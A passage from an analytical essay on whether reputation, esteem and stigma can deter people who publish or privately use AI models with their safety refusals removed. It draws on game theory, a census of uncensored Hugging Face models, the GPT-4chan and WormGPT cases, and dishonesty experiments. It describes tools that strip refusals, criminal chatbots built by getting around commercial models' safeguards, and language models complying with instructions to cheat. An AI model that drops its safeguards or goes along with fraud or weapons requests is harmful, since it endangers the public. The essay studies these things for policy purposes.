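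Friedman and Resnick prove that, for α below 0.3, no other arrangement does significantly better in a large population where a few mistakes or malicious acts are bound to happen. Established players must expect to do sufficiently better on average than newcomers, or somebody will defect and start again under a new name. Letting established players take from newcomers creates that gap with the least overall loss, because part of what newcomers lose goes to the established players. If newcomers instead began with low stakes until people trusted them, their loss would benefit nobody. The community also can't mistreat newcomers only after a defection, since in a large population almost every round follows one. Disposable names thus lead to distrust of newcomers, which harms honest newcomers as well as cheats.

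Newcomers face such dues outside the game too. Friedman and Resnick cite research on strangers who traded Magic cards online, where the trader without a reputation had to mail their card first and hope the other would send one back. Distrust also drives people away. In a support group for parents of premature babies, members discovered that a girl who said she was 15 had been deceiving them for months. Many stopped posting, the rest agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

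### A laboratory test

Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, tested the effect of name changes in an experiment with students at the University of Bonn. A buyer received 10 units of money and could send any part of it to a seller. The experimenter tripled whatever the buyer sent, and the seller decided how much to send back. Buyers then rated sellers, and later buyers could see the ratings. Sellers could erase their ratings and reappear as new in one version, but not in a second, and a third version had no ratings. Each version had 96 participants. Newcomers joined during the 20 rounds, so buyers could not tell them from sellers who had cheated and changed their names.

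When sellers could wipe their ratings, buyers sent less and sellers returned a smaller share of what they received. Buyers were especially wary of sellers who appeared to be new. The sellers seemed to divide into those who kept one name and dealt fairly and those who cheated and changed names repeatedly. Cheating paid better than fair dealing only where sellers could change their names.

The ratings still had some effect. Buyers made money on average by trusting sellers who could start again, and Wibral found suggestive evidence that these sellers were more trustworthy than sellers in the version without ratings. The stakes were low, at around 12 euros for an hour, so the experiment is better evidence about everyday cheating than about acts with a large benefit.

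Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, also found that distrust can limit cheating, but at the same time it limits cooperation with strangers. They analysed a population in which successful strategies spread. Some players cooperated only with those who had a good record, while others always defected and kept changing their names. The cooperators could win, but only if they cooperated with strangers less than half the time.

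### Acts that leave no record

Friedman and Resnick assume that every act enters a public record under some name, so o and a are both 1. They do this to separate the effects of name changes from those of poor information. The assumption fits reasonably well when a fine-tuner publishes an altered model under a handle. The fine-tuner can drop the handle, but others can then treat the next unknown handle with suspicion.

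The assumption does not fit a private local user, whose requests enter no public record. In the game, every defection harms a partner who is present, and the loss is recorded, but a private request involves no such partner. The user also never needs the trust of established players, so they cannot impose dues. Feldman and Chuang list two requirements for punishing defectors: permanent identities and traceable actions. They studied what happens without the first and left untraceable defection to future work. Friedman and Resnick's remedies, entry fees and pseudonyms that nobody can replace, likewise address only the first requirement.

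Even for published models, the 0.947 average is less reassuring than it seems because it covers only small harms. In the game, the victim of a defection loses two points, and a community of card traders can tolerate a few such losses. If a single person with a weapon could kill thousands, a community in which 95% of people behaved well would not be safe. Paying dues also deters only players who want points. Malicious players, who enjoy making others suffer, defect under any rule, so dues can only keep the other players cooperating despite them.

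The players in the game also have a reason to punish defectors, since any of them could be the next victim. The users of an altered model, however, may be glad that somebody published it. Whether they would punish or reward its publisher depends on what they value, and the game does not account for differences in values.

### Esteem under an assumed name

The players in Friedman and Resnick's game care about their reputations only because a good one gets them better treatment. In *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, Brennan and Pettit (2004) start instead from the view that people want others to think well of them for its own sake, and will behave better to achieve this. They trace this view to Adam Smith, David Hume and other early social theorists.

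People can earn esteem under an assumed name and care about keeping it. Brennan and Pettit's best example is Mary Ann Evans, who wrote as George Eliot. Readers admired George Eliot, and Evans had good reason to protect and add to that admiration even while they did not know who she was. Brennan and Pettit see no reason why someone with a respected online handle should feel differently, but they accept that the owner of a handle without a reputation has nothing to lose by behaving badly. This matches the second and third rows of the table above, although they argue from the history of literature and offer no measurements of online behaviour.

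They add that even an unknown user hopes to become known, and loses that chance by behaving badly. This seems a weak restraint when new names are easy to get. Someone who ruins an unknown handle can try again under another and loses only the time spent on the first.

Brennan and Pettit name three factors that make the desire for esteem a stronger influence on behaviour. The first is the chance that others will observe the act, although too much publicity can reduce esteem, because people think less of a good deed that looks like a bid for applause. The second is the size of the audience. The third is its quality, meaning how attentive and discerning the observers are, how much their opinion counts with others and how much esteem they enjoy themselves. All three are high for someone who posts the answer to a hard software problem on a mailing list for Linux experts. Brennan and Pettit conclude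 that the internet is an unusually good place to earn esteem, and that the desire for esteem should therefore support decent behaviour there.

Their argument also shows that the inequality slightly overstates the importance of names. Esteem and contempt do not depend on reputation. Someone who behaves badly in front of strangers knows that they think ill of him, and may mind, even if they will never recognise him again. Reputation extends the judgement to later occasions and to people who were not there. An anonymous uploader who reads angry comments under a model might therefore feel some of the sting even without a lasting name to lose. But somebody still has to see the act, so this correction does not apply to the private local user.

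How much an audience's esteem matters to someone depends on what that person thinks of the audience. Brennan and Pettit quote Hume's remark that we take more satisfaction in the approval of people we esteem than of people we despise. They use it to explain secret societies, such as the French mathematicians who published jointly under the name Nicolas Bourbaki and gave up the personal fame their work could have brought them. By keeping their membership secret, the members told each other that only esteem from within the group counted.

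The esteem of a small group can therefore outweigh the disapproval of a much larger public. Suppose 1,000 outsiders think badly of an act, and each one's opinion lowers the actor's standing by only 0.01 units because the actor barely cares what they think. Fifty insiders admire the act, and each one's admiration adds 0.5 units. The outsiders take away 10 units and the insiders add 25, so L is −15. If another thousand outsiders condemned the act, L would still be −5. Their condemnation might even raise the actor's standing, if the insiders admire people who provoke outsiders. Brennan and Pettit expect esteem to support "decent communication practices" online, but their mechanism supports whatever the actor's valued audience admires.

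An assumed name also limits how much esteem its owner can gain. Brennan and Pettit suppose that good reputations in different fields reinforce each other, so someone known as both a fine surgeon and a fine violinist gets more credit than the two reputations would bring separately. They write the total as R(X) + R(Y) + c × R(X) × R(Y), where R(X) and R(Y) are the reputations in the two fields and c is a positive constant. If the reputations are worth 4 and 5 and c is 0.2, the total is 13 when people know that both belong to one person and 9 when they don't. Someone who keeps a handle separate forgoes the difference but gains protection. Walter Scott was already known as a poet when he published his first novel anonymously, and Brennan and Pettit suggest that this protected his standing if the novel failed. A handle gives a fine-tuner with a respectable job the same protection, whether the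 work is a harmless experiment or something that colleagues would find disgraceful.

### Lasting names and connected names

A handle can thus be valuable to its owner and still keep what they do under it separate from the rest of their life. Moore's *Anonymity, Pseudonymity and Deliberation* distinguishes a name's durability from its connectedness. Durability is how hard the name is to replace. Connectedness is how far what people do under the name follows them into other parts of their lives, such as work, family and friendships. A legal name normally has both. A handle used for years on one site may be durable there without being connected to anything else, and a throwaway account is neither durable nor connected.

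In the inequality, durability determines whether a handle's owner can escape a loss by starting again, and connectedness determines how much the owner has to lose. Someone exposed under a durable but unconnected handle cannot lose a job or a marriage over it unless somebody discovers who they are. Moore treats that possibility as a third property, traceability, which is the ability of outsiders, such as the police or an intelligence agency, to link a name to a real person. A handle can be traceable but unconnected if the site records its users' identities and hides them from other users.

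Moore thinks durable but unconnected names may work best for political discussion. People can hold each other to what they said earlier, and nobody has to fear that a clumsy argument will reach their employer. His main evidence comes from the Huffington Post, which changed its rules for commenters twice. At first, commenters could easily open new accounts. The site then required them to verify their identities but let them keep public pseudonyms. Finally, it moved the comments to Facebook, where names and photographs appeared beside them. Moore and two colleagues collected 50 million comments from January 2013 to January 2015. Offensive language declined across the three phases, but most of the decline came with the move to verified pseudonyms. Insults directed at another commenter were more common under real names than under pseudonyms.

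This suggests that a name can improve someone's behaviour even if it isn't connected to the rest of their life. It is less clear that the names' durability caused the improvement, because verification also made commenters traceable, and some may have become more careful because the site now knew who they were. The rules also changed for everyone at once, so other changes over those two years could have contributed. Moore calls the evidence far from decisive. Reputation may also be less effective at deterring someone who wants help with a weapon, because they may want that help much more than the commenters wanted to post insults.

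Moore also borrows a distinction between privacy, which hides the fact that someone has done a thing, and anonymity, which hides only who did it. In the inequality, privacy lowers o and anonymity lowers a. An anonymous upload leaves a public trace that investigators can work on, and a slip by the uploader may later connect it to a name. A private request leaves no such trace, so even a surgeon with a lifetime's reputation under a durable, connected name could make one at home without risking that reputation.

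## Pseudonymous fine-tuners: what they can lose, and in whose eyes

When someone publishes an altered model, others can usually see the upload and connect it to at least a handle, which meets two of the conditions for a reputational sanction. Whether criticism would deter the owner depends on the other two: how much they care about the handle's reputation, and whether the people whose opinions matter to them disapprove.

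### A few large accounts and hundreds of small ones

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, describes in detail the accounts that publish these models. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords and collected everything published by 15 accounts known to be prolific. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to categorize the 17,727 candidates, which dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 rejected about 30% as irrelevant. It classed 3,471 of the rest as original uncensored models and 8,164 as repackaged copies, which redistributors had compressed to run on ordinary computers. The remainder were merged models and harmful datasets.

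The originals came from at least 1,055 accounts. Of these, 61% had published only one original, and 22 accounts had made 31% of all the originals.

| Accounts that published | Number of accounts | Original models | Models per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | about 644 | about 644 (19%) | 1 |
| Several models | about 389 | about 1,751 (50%) | 4.5 |
| The most models | 22 | about 1,076 (31%) | 49 |

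Redistribution is more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the repackaged copies. One describes itself as a team and another says it belongs to that team, so a single group may have made 40% of the copies. Only 24% of producers also repackage models.

No person checked GPT-5's classifications, and 10a Labs did not measure how often they were wrong. The search also favoured large accounts, because the researchers collected everything from 15 prolific producers but found a small account's model only if its listing contained one of their keywords. The true share of the largest accounts is therefore probably somewhat lower than 31%. The study also leaves out private collections and other hosting sites, including Chinese ones.

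Other counts differ, mostly because they define the models differently. 10a Labs cites a 2025 count by the researcher Bahrad Sokhansanj, who profiled 8,608 uncensored models and found that the top 5% of producers had made 60% of them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, and all 84 that they checked in a random sample were uncensored. But they counted any model without proper safeguards, including some that nobody had ever trained to refuse, one of which had more than 19 million downloads. No fine-tuner had removed anything from those models, so the larger total is a poor guide to the number of fine-tuners.

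Counts based on labels also run into the thousands. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by the most popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 tagged as having no safeguards in July. A fine-tuner who wants to avoid attention can leave the label off, so these counts may miss the most secretive people. Researchers who have looked at who made the models agree that a small minority of accounts made a large share of them.

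### Which accounts have something to lose

The owners of most of the roughly 644 accounts that published a single uncensored model probably have almost no reputation to lose, so criticism would do little to deter them.

The figure of 644 probably overstates how many people are in this position. 10a Labs counted only uncensored models, so some of these accounts may have a long record of publishing ordinary ones. Others may have been new in early 2026 and have published more since. The researchers also did not try to identify anyone, so they would have counted a person with several accounts as several producers.

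The largest accounts have more to protect. The biggest redistributor has been active since at least January 2024 and takes requests from the public, which have led to about 3,000 discussions. Its owners could open a new account, but users would have to find it and learn to trust its files. A producer can also earn money from a good name. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of the model family most often used in applications. An unknown creator would have been less likely to get the work.

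Some of these accounts may also value the opinion of people who have no interest in uncensored models. One of the three largest redistributors has published more than 26,000 models, and the study identified only 364 of them as uncensored copies. Most of its users presumably came for something else, and some might object if they learned that it was repackaging models that help with weapons. Another of the three chose models whose names or descriptions advertised that they were uncensored. Its followers had probably come for exactly that. (The study puts uncensored models at 6% of the first account's output, but its own numbers give about 1.4%, so its estimates of how far each account specialises are only rough.)

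Even if criticism persuaded a large producer to stop, others could easily take over. Removing a model's refusals used to require expertise, but a free tool that automates the work came into use in November 2025. 10a Labs found that producers made about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. The tool may not explain the whole increase, since developers were also releasing more capable open models to alter.

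Automation may also have lowered the value of a fine-tuner's name. When the work was difficult, a fine-tuner could earn esteem for skill under an assumed name, as George Eliot did. Few people are likely to admire someone for running a tool that anyone can use.

### Do copies outlive the account?

Persuading a fine-tuner to take a model down would also achieve little if other people kept copies. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for every original and concluded that removing the original "does not meaningfully reduce availability", because the copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites.

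The main example in the 10a Labs study is the account that specialised in redistributing uncensored models and had published 936 repackaged copies. The account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs writes that the copies persist elsewhere, but the only count it reports is from before the disappearance. The originals may still be available, and other accounts may have repackaged the same models, but 10a Labs doesn't report how many of the 936 this applies to. It also doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account.

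The number of copies per original also varies widely around the average of 2.4. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. Without that producer, the overall average falls to about 1.9. The study does not report how many originals had no copies. If a fine-tuner deleted an original with no copies, only people who had already downloaded it would still have it.

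The study also describes redistribution as the narrowest point in the supply, where action against a few accounts would have the largest effect. This fits poorly with its example if the disappearance of one of the three largest redistributors made little difference. If redistribution were a bottleneck, losing an account with 11% of all the copies should have made some models harder to get. A follow-up count could settle the matter, but the study does not include one.

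Lin and colleagues provide better evidence that models spread beyond a single site. They found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other leading platforms. This shows that deleting a Hugging Face account often leaves a model available elsewhere. But they too measured how widely models had spread, not whether copies survive when the original is gone.

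The claim is still plausible, because a model stays available if one holder keeps it online. Suppose three accounts hold the same model, and each independently has a 50% chance of withdrawing it if criticised. The chance that all three withdraw it is one in eight. Criticism can therefore change the behaviour of many individuals and still leave most models available.

### A developer who uses his own name

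Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the tool that automates the removal of refusals, defends his work in the press under his own name. Anyone who disapproves can find out who he is and what he did, so both o and a are 1.

He told Michigan Public that AI models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. He objects to a few large companies deciding what models may discuss, which he says creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. He is working to keep his tool available in case hosts start taking down uncensored models.

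One can dispute the comparison with a search engine. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told Michigan Public he worried most that altered models can encourage a user, for instance by cheerfully praising a plan to build a bomb. A search engine does not do that, and encouragement might matter a great deal to someone isolated. But Weidmann's argument about power does not depend on the comparison, and people who accept that argument will see removing refusals as a public service.

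Condemnation from AI companies and officials is therefore unlikely to shame him, because they are the people he thinks have too much control. It may even improve his standing in his own community. The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports his claims that people have used the tool to make more than 3,500 models and have downloaded them over 13 million times. He also told the newspaper that he had removed the restrictions from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, which sounds more like pride than embarrassment.

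Nobody has independently confirmed his figures in these reports, but 10a Labs found that people used the tool to make 54% of new original uncensored models in early 2026. People can use a tool without admiring the person who made it, and Weidmann may have suffered career or personal losses that he did not mention to journalists. His case still shows that someone can be fully identifiable, know that many people disapprove and carry on.

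### Is weapons help a separate matter?

Weidmann defends removing refusals in general. His interviews don't show what he or the users of his tool would think of someone who used an altered model to plan a mass killing. They might regard refusals as censorship and still despise anyone who wanted help with a weapon. If so, people who reject a stigma against uncensored models could still support one against weapons help.

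There appears to be no good evidence either way. Neither 10a Labs nor Lin and colleagues asked fine-tuners what they approve of, and neither treated weapons as a separate category when describing how people use uncensored models. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on the code-sharing site GitHub, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. Others offered sexual role-play or help with programming. The researchers judged 25% of the applications explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud. The people who posted these on a public site evidently did not expect much disgrace, at least under the names they used. But people who tolerate hacking tools may still object to helping with mass killing.

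Some companies that sell access to altered models claim to draw a line at violence. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes one that says it is working on preventing violence, although it does not yet have robust identity checks. The company said this to the press, so its statement may show what it expects outsiders to condemn, not what its customers would refuse to tolerate.

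It is hard to infer a fine-tuner's views from the models they publish, because someone who wanted a model for writing fiction could publish the same files as someone who wanted one for an attack. According to The Insider, a Meta model that journalists had altered with Weidmann's tool answered questions about poison that the original had refused. Such a model may help a novelist as well as a murderer. A community that objected only to weapons help would have to judge publishers by something else, such as how they advertised the model or whether they had trained it on weapons material.

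Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others that could be used for them stayed up. If a fine-tuner can avoid disgrace by deleting a sentence from a model's description, disapproval will change descriptions more than models. It would be better to direct disapproval at deliberately training a model to help with weapons, since someone who did that could hardly claim to be protecting free inquiry.

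To look for this distinction in public records, researchers could read the roughly 3,000 discussions on the largest redistributor's request page and see whether the redistributor ever turned down a model because of its purpose, and whether other users objected. They could also compare the comments on models advertised for harmful uses with those on ordinary uncensored models. Until somebody does this, it would be rash to assume either that the community would enforce a norm against weapons help or that it has no such norm.

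### GPT-4chan: a named author condemned by his peers

These reports describe no organised campaign against Weidmann, but Yannic Kilcher's critics did organise one against him. In June 2022 Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about GPT-4chan, a model he had fine-tuned on posts from a message board notorious for racism and other hateful speech. Bots running the model had posted more than 30,000 messages there with no notice that a machine had written them. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

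GPT-4chan is a useful test because people in Kilcher's profession condemned him by name, although the model had nothing to do with weapons and he had trained it to imitate hateful posts, not to stop refusing requests. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, accused him of experimenting on people without their consent. Two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, then circulated a statement saying that his actions deserved censure. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers.

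It is hard to find evidence that the video harmed Kilcher. Andrey Kurenkov, writing in the online AI magazine The Gradient (2022), reports that it had 143,000 views, making it Kilcher's fifth most watched, and 6,600 likes. Kilcher earned no advertising income from it, but his audience seems to have liked it, and Kurenkov thought the controversy had clearly benefited him as a YouTuber. Neither Kurenkov nor Mellor reports that Kilcher lost a job, a contract or a collaborator, but both wrote within weeks of the video and would have missed slower losses, such as fewer invitations.

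Kilcher had audiences besides the researchers who signed. According to The Gradient, users of Hacker News and Reddit's machine learning forum were generally favourable, while those on Hugging Face and LessWrong were mostly critical. Kilcher had often criticised AI ethics researchers, and messages on his chat server suggest that he and his followers expected a hostile reaction from them. He answered some of their criticism with a joke at their expense. Condemnation by experts he already disagreed with probably did him little damage, though the signatories also included many researchers outside AI ethics whose respect he may have wanted.

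People who criticised Kilcher also risked abuse. After Oakden-Rayner spoke out, she received transphobic and otherwise hateful messages, which he condemned. Players in Friedman and Resnick's game earn a point for punishing a defector, but a critic who can expect abuse has a reason to stay quiet. When fewer people criticise an act, the stigma against it looks weaker.

Most of the criticism concerned the bots. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer could understand why someone would build and test such a model, but not why its creator would let it post 30,000 unfiltered messages. The Stanford statement also accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on hateful speech. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the experiment inappropriate, but explained in the same discussion that his company had first decided to keep the model because it might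 be useful to researchers.

The bots gave people something specific to condemn. Someone who publishes a model that could help with weapons may never do anything so visible. If harm comes, someone else will carry it out, perhaps years later, and the fine-tuner can argue that nobody has shown a link to the model. Kilcher made a similar argument when he asked his critics for a concrete instance of harm that other available models could not have caused. Kurenkov replied that this was like releasing a malware toolkit and calling it safe because nobody had yet reported an attack.

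Copies of GPT-4chan survived both the condemnation and the removal of the original. Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then ended it, but The Gradient counted more than 1,400 downloads before that, and several people posted links to copies elsewhere. In the discussion that KCramer opened, a user who found the files blocked got a reply from someone who had already copied them to two other public sites. The 10a Labs study has no observation of this kind, although this one covers only a single, unusually famous model, which people had extra reason to save. The copies were already public when the Stanford statement appeared on 21 June, so the signatories could hope to influence future releases but not to undo this one.

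### WormGPT: a handle with a history

WormGPT was a chatbot marketed to criminals in 2023. Its creator sold it under a handle on HackForums, an online marketplace for hacking tools, and promised it would help customers break the law. Like GPT-4chan, it ran on a version of the open-weight model GPT-J. But customers paid for a service and did not receive the model's weights, so the seller could shut it down, which Kilcher could not do with copies of GPT-4chan.

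The journalist Brian Krebs identified the seller, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, and interviewed him for his site, Krebs on Security (2023). The seller had used the forum since early 2021 and had told several members his first name and country. A forum feature linked his account to an earlier nickname, which also appeared on social media accounts connected to his real name. The history of his handle had brought him customers, but it also made him easy to trace.

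He had started to change the service before the article appeared. At the end of July, WormGPT's Telegram channel described the coverage as unfair and the service as "uncensored, not blackhat" ("blackhat" is hackers' slang for criminal). He told Krebs that he had barred several subjects, including murder, kidnapping, drug trafficking, child sexual abuse material and ransomware. He hoped to make WormGPT useful for legitimate security work and to return to such work himself.

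On the crime forums, though, he was still selling malware. Krebs on Security found that in late July he was telling potential customers that WormGPT could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss. He was presenting himself as a reformer to journalists and as a useful supplier to criminals. Bad press might ruin his chances of a respectable career, and a tool that refused too many requests would lose him customers.

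The article came out on 8 August 2023. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, dates the closure to the same day. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, a security company's study of four crime forums, found that one of the developers had announced changes to the service only the day before. He seems to have still been planning to continue, so the article may well have changed his mind. But the closing announcement gave media attention in general as the reason, and it followed weeks of bad press, so we can't be sure that being named was decisive.

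### Shame or fear of the police

If publicity did end WormGPT, it might have done so by making the seller ashamed, threatening his reputation or making him afraid of prosecution. Simonovich infers from the rapid closure that the people behind WormGPT wanted to stay anonymous and feared legal trouble. This is plausible, since Krebs had just publicly identified the seller of a tool for committing crimes. But Simonovich cites no statement or police action to support it. The seller had also talked freely to Krebs about his business, calling himself "an open book", which someone terrified of prosecution would be unlikely to do.

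Private shame fits the evidence worst. Someone ashamed of helping criminals would presumably have stopped offering them malware, but he kept offering it after he began telling the public that WormGPT was not a criminal tool. He may have sincerely objected to murder and child abuse, which he barred, and been less troubled by computer crime. His conduct in July looks more like an attempt to manage how outsiders saw him. He could have been protecting his reputation, his legal position or both, because deleting an incriminating advertisement helps with each.

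He may also have stopped for commercial reasons. By his own account he had about 200 paying customers, and even the closing announcement said that anyone could get similar results by tricking ChatGPT. Sophos found forum users who alleged that WormGPT had been a scam all along, and one whose licence had stopped working. A seller with angry customers and an easily replaced product might close without feeling shame or fear.

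These explanations have different implications for weapons help. If fear of prosecution was the main cause, a similar effect would require laws against publishing or selling the model and police willing to enforce them. A seller who had broken no law, or who lived where nobody would prosecute him, could ignore such an article. But naming people could deter those who want a respectable career, even where publishing the model is legal, if concern for such a career mattered most. We can't tell from the WormGPT case how much each contributed, because the article exposed the seller to both risks at once.

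The criminal forum users whom Sophos observed imposed reputational sanctions for cheating customers and attracting attention, not for helping people commit crimes. They complained that malicious chatbots were overpriced, did not work or were frauds, and at least one advised others to avoid WormGPT because the press had covered it so widely. Friedman and Resnick's card traders enforced honest dealing in the same way. A handle's value on such a forum therefore gives its owner a reason to deliver what they promised, including malware.

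### What the closure did to supply

Exposure stopped one man from selling under one name, at least openly, but it did not stop others from offering the same thing. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that the day after WormGPT closed, a seller was advertising Evil-GPT for ten dollars as the best alternative. Besides WormGPT and FraudGPT, another well-known product, Sophos noted eight models that were on the forums it studied or had been shared with the forums' users. WormGPT's own team may also have been able to carry on. WormGPT's seller told Krebs that other programmers had done most of the work, and the article did not name them.

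The press had made the name infamous, and other sellers evidently expected it to attract customers. Simonovich examined two chatbots that unrelated sellers had launched as WormGPT in October 2024 and February 2025. One had a Telegram channel with around 7,500 members. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another, WormGPT 4, which sellers began promoting around 27 September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. Its channel had 571 subscribers. Joining a channel does not show that someone bought the product or committed a crime with it.

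In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review of the criminal market at the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho think it very unlikely that any of these products technically descend from the original. Sellers usually take a commercial model such as Google's Gemini, get around its safeguards and resell access under a menacing name. Simonovich found that one of the two chatbots he tested ran on xAI's Grok in this way, while the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. KawaiiGPT, a free rival, also draws on existing models. Its creator claimed more than 500 registered users, according to Unit 42.

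We cannot know how many imitators there would have been without the exposure. Interest in AI was growing rapidly, and sellers might have launched similar products anyway. The forum user's advice to avoid WormGPT suggests that publicity may also have driven away some cautious criminals. We can reasonably conclude that the exposure hurt one seller and did not shrink the market, but not that it made the market grow.

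WormGPT was easy to replace because it offered little that its rivals could not. Lin and colleagues found that experienced users on underground forums also teach newcomers to build their own cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT. A model that gave real help with a weapon of mass destruction might take rare expertise or data that few people had. Its maker would then be hard to replace, and dissuading that one person before publication could keep the model out of circulation.

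## Private local users: restraint when nobody is watching

Public criticism cannot reach someone who runs a model at home as long as their requests stay on one machine, although it can reach a fine-tuner who publishes that model.

Such a person may still hold back out of conscience or fear that others could learn of the request later. They might talk about it or buy something suspicious, or police might search their computer before or after an attack.

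Users can expose themselves by talking about what they have done. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have consulted an "uncensored" AI. The Counter Extremism Project's *Pro-ISIS RocketChat User Posts Alleged AI Conversation Regarding Explosives Use* (2026) adds that the participant said a paid version of the program would explain how to make explosives. The project's researchers tried the program and could not confirm this, and the conversation remains unverified.

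The Counter Extremism Project also identifies the program as a platform called Uncensored AI. If so, the request probably went to a company's servers, and the participant was not a private local user. The case still suggests that some people will volunteer evidence against themselves to an audience they expect to approve.

### Claims that nobody can check

Economists have studied how people behave when nobody is watching by asking them to roll a die or toss a coin in private and paying them according to the result they report. A participant who rolls a two can claim a six without risk of being caught. But researchers know roughly what a large group of honest people would report, so they can measure how dishonest a group is without identifying who lied.

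*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It scored the reports on a scale where 0 is the average claim of an honest group and 1 is the largest possible claim. The average score was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid a dollar for each spot, honest people would claim $3.50 on average, people with no scruples would claim $6, and a score of 0.234 would mean an average claim of about $4.10. Scores hardly rose as the most participants could gain went from a few cents to $50, and those who repeated the task claimed less, if anything.

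Conscience does not fully explain the participants' restraint, because the experimenter still saw every claim and a high one could look suspicious. Abeler and colleagues tested whether this mattered by having students draw a chip worth £4 or £10 from an envelope in private. In one version only 5 of the 50 chips were worth £10, so a claim of £10 looked doubtful. In the other version 30 of them were, and the same claim looked normal. They sized the groups so that about 131 students in each would draw £4. In the first group 80 students reported £4, and in the second only 43 did. If nobody claimed less than they drew, about 39% of those who drew £4 lied in the first group and 67% in the second. Many students were evidently willing to lie when a £10 claim would not look suspicious.

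In another of their experiments, students could claim between £1 and £10. Some drew a chip by hand, so that only they knew its number. For others, a computer made the draw and kept a record, but the experimenter could not link the record to a particular student. Students claimed considerably less when the computer kept a record, although no one could have named or punished them. This supports Brennan and Pettit's point that people mind being thought badly of even by observers who cannot identify them.

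Abeler and colleagues conclude that people tell the truth both because they want to be honest and because they want to look honest. Only the first motive can restrain a private local user, who never has to make a claim that others might doubt. The participants therefore probably showed more restraint than conscience alone would produce.

A stigma might also affect private conduct by changing what people believe others do. Abeler and colleagues tried to change such beliefs by asking students to imagine that either few or many earlier participants had claimed £10. On average, the "few" group estimated that 41% had really done so, and the "many" group estimated 62%. But 55% of the "few" group claimed £10 themselves, compared with 49% of the "many" group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to detect effects below about 15 percentage points, and it didn't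 test beliefs about what other people condemn, which is what a stigma concerns. Even so, it gives little reason to expect people to refrain from asking for weapons help just because they had heard that hardly anyone asks.

Experiments on generosity also show that people don't simply take whatever they can. In a dictator game, one participant receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Participants gave away an average of 28 cents of each dollar, according to a 2011 review by Christoph Engel that Abeler and colleagues cite. This average combines games in which the experimenter knew what each person gave with games in which nobody knew, so it is weaker evidence about unobserved conduct than the die rolls.

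### Getting a machine to do it

Someone who asks a model for help hands part of the work to a machine, and this may make it easier to do wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first two main studies, with 597 and 801 participants, people reported ten die rolls and earned one cent for each spot they reported. They could report the rolls themselves or instruct a program to do so, and the researchers varied how participants gave the instructions.

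| How the rolls were reported | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | About 95% |
| The participant told the program which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| The participant chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | About 15% |

The dial let participants get the money without telling the program to lie. Köbis and colleagues think this kind of vagueness makes cheating feel less wrong, because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

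A person who wants help with a weapon would find this kind of self-deception harder. Unlike "maximise profit", a request for a way to kill many people doesn't sound innocent, even if it leaves every step to the model. But the person could break the project into dull technical questions and avoid thinking about what the answers were for. The experiments do not test how much that would ease their guilt when lives are at stake.

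Köbis and colleagues also compared machines with human helpers. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both, and paid 975 others to carry out instructions. In the die-roll task, people did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a second task, participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

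The helpers differed much more. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the human helpers complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The four language models in the study complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. A human helper's conscience can therefore prevent cheating that the requester's own conscience allows. A person with an uncensored model needs no human helper for tasks the model can do, so only their own conscience restrains them.

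The researchers reduced the models' compliance by adding warnings. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A company can add this ban to every request that passes through its service, but someone who runs a model at home can leave it out.

### From spare change to mass killing

The people in these experiments stood to gain a few cents or dollars, usually from a research budget. In almost a dozen of the studies that Abeler and colleagues collected, the money came from another participant, and people behaved much the same. Conduct in the die-roll task predicts some conduct outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues' examples are fare-dodging, misbehaviour at school and deceptive selling, but nobody has shown that the task predicts willingness to commit murder.

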